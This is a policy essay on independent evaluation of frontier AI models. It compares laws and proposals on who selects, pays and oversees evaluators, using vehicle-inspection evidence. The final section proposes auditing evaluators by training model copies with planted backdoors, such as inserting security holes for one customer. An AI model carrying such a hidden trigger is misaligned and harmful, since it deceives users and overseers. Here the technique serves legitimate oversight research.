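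California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and states that no developer has to use one. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that signing is voluntary, but developers that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

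The idea of letting companies choose among licensed private overseers is older than these laws. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the goals of regulation and license several private regulators to meet them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark had already set out the model in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

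Two more recent proposals would give governments a larger role. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The plan calls for mandatory testing by government agencies "and/or third-party organizations they license", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Under the plan, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

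| Law or proposal | Must developers be evaluated? | Who picks the evaluator? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's act | Yes, if they are large | The developer | Signed in July; audits start in 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | No | The developer | Signed in September; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if they sign and can find an evaluator | The developer | In use |
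| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | The developer, from a licensed list | Academic proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | The developer, or an agency at random | Company proposal |
| Amodei's plan | Yes | Agencies test models themselves or license others to do it | Outline for a law |

Amodei's plan has uncertain prospects. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and want to regulate AI, but one academic Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

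A licence determines who may test models, but not who tests which developer, so a law based on Amodei's plan could still let developers choose their evaluators. That choice would matter more than it does now, because a pass is worth far more to a developer when a failure can block a release. California avoided a smaller version of this problem. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have given developers of certified systems a defence against some civil claims, according to Pillsbury. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

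Vehicle inspection pass rates rose with competition in New York, Sweden and Chile, which is a strong reason to worry about letting the inspected party choose the inspector. The evidence that assigning inspectors would help is weaker. None of the five programmes assigned each owner to a particular station, so the case for assignment is theoretical.

Assigning AI evaluators is also harder than assigning smog stations. Any station can test nearly any car, whereas Apollo Research mainly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks. An agency would need a separate list of evaluators for each kind of risk. It would need to give evaluators a legal right of access, since a developer that could turn away the assigned evaluator would in effect still be choosing its own. Anthropic's framework would entitle evaluators to the developer's most capable models, the unredacted risk report and reasonable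 answers to questions.

Developers can have legitimate reasons to object to some evaluators, such as poor security. But a developer allowed to strike one name from a list of five without giving a reason would presumably strike the strictest, which would give every evaluator an incentive not to be the strictest. The agency should therefore require a reason for each objection and decide whether the reason is good enough.

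Assignments also have to last long enough for evaluators to learn how a developer works. A fixed term of two or three years that the developer can't shorten or renew would allow this while avoiding the long client relationships that Short and Toffel's review linked to leniency.

Developers could set up such a scheme by contract without waiting for a law, but it would bind only those that signed. Amodei objects to self-regulation on the grounds that a single company's defection could endanger the public.

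### Who pays

The California and Illinois laws both forbid fees that depend on the result. California lets evaluators charge the developer "reasonable market rates". In Illinois, neither the evaluator nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Banning result-based fees isn't enough, because smog stations that charged the same fee for a pass or a failure were lenient too. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditors may still think future work or continued access depends on a favourable report. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on paying auditors in ways that don't depend on the audited company.

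They list several possible payers: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend any yet, because there is little evidence on how well each option works. Anthropic's framework also suggests government money or a common industry fund.

A common fund would achieve little if developers still chose the evaluator. Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million:

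- If the developer chooses the evaluator and the fund pays, an evaluator that the developer drops still loses $2 million.
- If an agency assigns the evaluator and the developer pays a fixed bill, the evaluator receives $2 million whether its report is kind or harsh.

The second arrangement removes the reason for leniency even though the developer pays, as long as the developer can't withhold the money. A government that can make only one of these reforms should therefore change who selects the evaluator. The vehicle evidence doesn't provide a direct test of this conclusion, because the owner paid in all five programmes. California's roadside testers were much stricter than its stations, but the state both paid the testers and decided which cars they tested, so their results don't show how much each of these mattered.

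A fund would also have to cover the cost of running the models. METR's investigation of an OpenAI security incident used about $400,000 worth of access that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. An evaluator that pays its own staff can still depend on the developer for access this expensive. The law could require developers to provide free access up to a set amount, so that the access would no longer be a favour.

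Brundage and colleagues focus particularly on payment by insurers or regulators. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate report. But a policy pays out only up to its limit, so an insurer has little financial reason to care about damage beyond that. Insurers also compete for developers' business. Insurers seem better suited to paying for checks on ordinary failures than on catastrophic ones. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to be most useful for ordinary operational risks.

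Another safeguard is to limit the share of an evaluator's income that can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often use a limit of 10 or 15 per cent. If all its clients paid the same amount, an evaluator would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent. There may not be seven leading developers willing to hire it, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. They add that an evaluator could meet the limit more easily by also doing other kinds of work.

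### What else the evaluator may sell

Income from other work makes an evaluator less dependent on testing fees, but selling other services to a developer it tests can create a new conflict of interest. A rule should therefore restrict what an evaluator sells to the developers it tests, without restricting its other business.

The record of vehicle inspections moderately supports banning evaluators from selling other services. California's test-only stations were once stricter than stations that also did repairs, but separating tests from repairs didn't end cheating in Mexico City or Chile. A ban may help, but it can't replace control over who selects the evaluator.

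Brundage and colleagues want a strict separation between auditing and other services such as consulting. Illinois may have partly adopted this. Before the governor signed the bill, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* described it as barring any financial interest between auditor and developer except payment for the audit. That could rule out consulting contracts, depending on how broadly the state reads "financial interest". SB 813 is looser because it doesn't ban evaluators from selling developers other services, though it tells the agency to consider whether an evaluator manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the developer's control.

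A rule for AI evaluators also has to cover what they buy from developers. A garage buys nothing from the motorists whose cars it tests, but Accenture is a major customer of Anthropic. A developer that could offer its evaluator a discount or early access to a new product could reward a favorable report without paying a higher fee.

Some evaluators may hope to work for the developer later. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period before anyone may move between an evaluator and a developer. Brundage and colleagues support this but worry that a long period would exclude too many of the few qualified people. They suggest that recent employees of AI companies could work on a narrow technical part of an audit, under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the developer.

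### One evaluator or several

More competition made vehicle inspectors more lenient, but vehicle inspection is a mature technology. Every station in a programme runs the same exhaust test, so a new station is unlikely to invent a better one. AI evaluators are still working out what to test and how. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that competition between private bodies would help society discover new ways to govern with advanced AI. The vehicle studies omit this benefit because vehicle inspection offers little of it.

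Different evaluators may also find different faults. Suppose two evaluators each have a 70 per cent chance of finding a particular fault, and their chances are independent. The probability that the public learns of the fault depends on the rules for publication:

one evaluator, which must publish: 70%

two evaluators, which must both publish: 1 − 0.3² = 91%

two evaluators, with the developer publishing the kinder report: 0.7² = 49%

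A second evaluator therefore leaves the public better informed if both must publish their reports, but worse informed if the developer can choose which one to publish. In practice the gain would be smaller than 21 points, because evaluators who read the same research tend to miss the same faults.

A sole evaluator has other weaknesses. It may be slow, and developers waiting in a queue would press for a deadline after which they could release their models anyway, so a late evaluation would have the same effect as a pass. The evaluator may also grow too close to the few companies it deals with, and lobbyists would have only one organisation to win over. If its method is poor, no other evaluator has the access needed to show this. Brundage and colleagues favour a broad pool of auditors partly to avoid such a single point of failure.

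The main argument for a single evaluator is that it would not have to compete for customers. It could also apply one standard to every developer and build more expertise than several small rivals. There are few leading developers, so one well-funded organisation might be able to evaluate them all. If it served for a fixed term, as Chile's inspection firms do, the authority could replace it when the term ended.

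But an evaluator can be replaced only if another one bids. Chile's inspection tenders attracted fewer than three bidders on average, even though the work uses standard machines. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of the most capable AI. An evaluator that lost a five-year contract might close before it could bid for the next one.

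Hadfield and Clark address leniency differently. In their model, private regulators compete for clients but lose their licences unless they show that they achieve the outcomes the government demands. The regulators could then compete on price and convenience, but not by being lenient on safety.

This could work for vehicles, because a government can measure at the roadside how many certified cars are dirty. For AI, the most important outcomes are rare disasters, and several years without one would be weak evidence of which regulator was doing a good job. Governments would probably end up approving methods instead of measuring outcomes, which makes it easier for regulators to compete through leniency. Licensing and frequent visits didn't prevent such competition in Chile.

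Most of the benefits of having several evaluators don't depend on developers choosing among them. An agency could license several, assign two to each high-stakes model, publish both reports and give more work to those that find serious faults. Evaluators would then compete for the agency's approval. This arrangement seems better than a single operator while evaluation methods are unsettled, though no vehicle programme has tried it. A government institute could be one of the evaluators, and Anthropic's framework says government evaluation could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators.

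### Who checks the evaluators

The new laws provide for little checking of evaluators' work. Under SB 813, California's agency must write procedures for suspending an evaluator on grounds such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or doubtful competence. Evaluators must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but the law doesn't tell the agency to repeat any of their work.

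In Illinois, a developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of each audit and keeps the full version. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. Sweden's accreditation agency similarly couldn't get the failure rates of the stations it supervised.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States set up after the Enron scandal to oversee financial auditors. It would set standards for auditors, inspect their work, fine them and revoke their credentials. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Nobody has built such a body for AI yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a June proposal by OpenAI for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than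 on the institutions that would assess models.

Repeating an audit can expose one lenient evaluator among strict ones. But if all of them are lenient, their results will agree, so the oversight body also needs some cases where it already knows the answer.

### Models with planted faults

The oversight body could create such cases by training a copy of a model to misbehave in a specific way, such as inserting a security hole into any program it writes for a certain customer. It would then present the copy to an evaluator as an ordinary job, just as a covert auditor brings an emissions inspector a car prepared to fail.

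Suppose a careful evaluator misses 10 per cent of such faults, and a lenient one, which spends less time looking, misses 30 per cent. Each gets five trials. The chance of at least one miss is:

lenient evaluator: 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

careful evaluator: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The test flags most lenient evaluators, but also many careful ones. If one evaluator in five is lenient, about two-thirds of the evaluators with at least one miss will be careful.

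An authority that revoked licences after a single miss would soon lose most of its careful evaluators. Only 59 per cent of them would keep their licences after one round of five trials, and about one in five after three rounds. Evaluators might also refuse the hardest cases, or protect themselves by reporting faults in every model.

Fines are less drastic, but the authority still has to decide how many misses to allow. Suppose leniency is worth $1 million to an evaluator over the period of the five trials. To deter it, the fine must make leniency cost at least $1 million more, on average, than care does:

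fine needed = $1 million ÷ (lenient evaluator's chance of a fine − careful evaluator's chance)

| Fine after | Lenient evaluator fined | Careful evaluator fined | Fine needed | Average cost to a careful evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 miss or more | 83% | 41% | $2.4 million | $970,000 |
| 2 misses or more | 47% | 8% | $2.6 million | $210,000 |
| 3 misses or more | 16% | 1% | $6.5 million | $55,000 |

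Fining evaluators only after a second miss hardly changes the fine needed but cuts the cost to careful evaluators by nearly four-fifths. Waiting for a third miss protects them further, but a small evaluator might not be able to pay a $6.5 million fine and so wouldn't be fully deterred by it.

More trials would distinguish lenient evaluators from careful ones much better. With 40 trials and a limit of eight misses, the authority would penalise 94 per cent of lenient evaluators and 4 per cent of careful ones. But running 40 disguised evaluations is impractical when each takes several weeks. The authority could instead plant eight faults in each of five models, though this would be less informative than 40 separate trials because a team that rushes one job will probably miss several faults in it.

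When trials are few, the authority should treat a missed fault mainly as a reason to look more closely. It could have another evaluator repeat some of the first one's real evaluations, or assign the first evaluator fewer models until it improves. It should revoke a licence only for repeated failure or for concealment. A single case could be enough if the evaluator's logs show that its tests triggered the planted fault but its report doesn't mention the fault. California likewise revokes smog inspectors' licences for proven fraud rather than for a low score.

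It is harder to test an AI evaluator with a planted fault than to test a car inspector with a broken catalytic converter. Only the developer can supply a copy of an unreleased model, and the developer might warn the evaluator. The authority could plant a fault in a model that anyone can download, but an evaluator with a handful of clients would notice that none of them had sent it. The evaluator might then assign its best staff, as some Swedish firms did when Swedac's inspectors visited new stations. The results would then reflect the best work the evaluator can do rather than the work it does for a client it wants to keep.

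Planted faults may also be easier to find than the ones that arise in ordinary training, so a good score could overstate the evaluator's ability. The authority should also include copies without a planted fault, because otherwise an evaluator that reported a fault in every model would get a perfect score.
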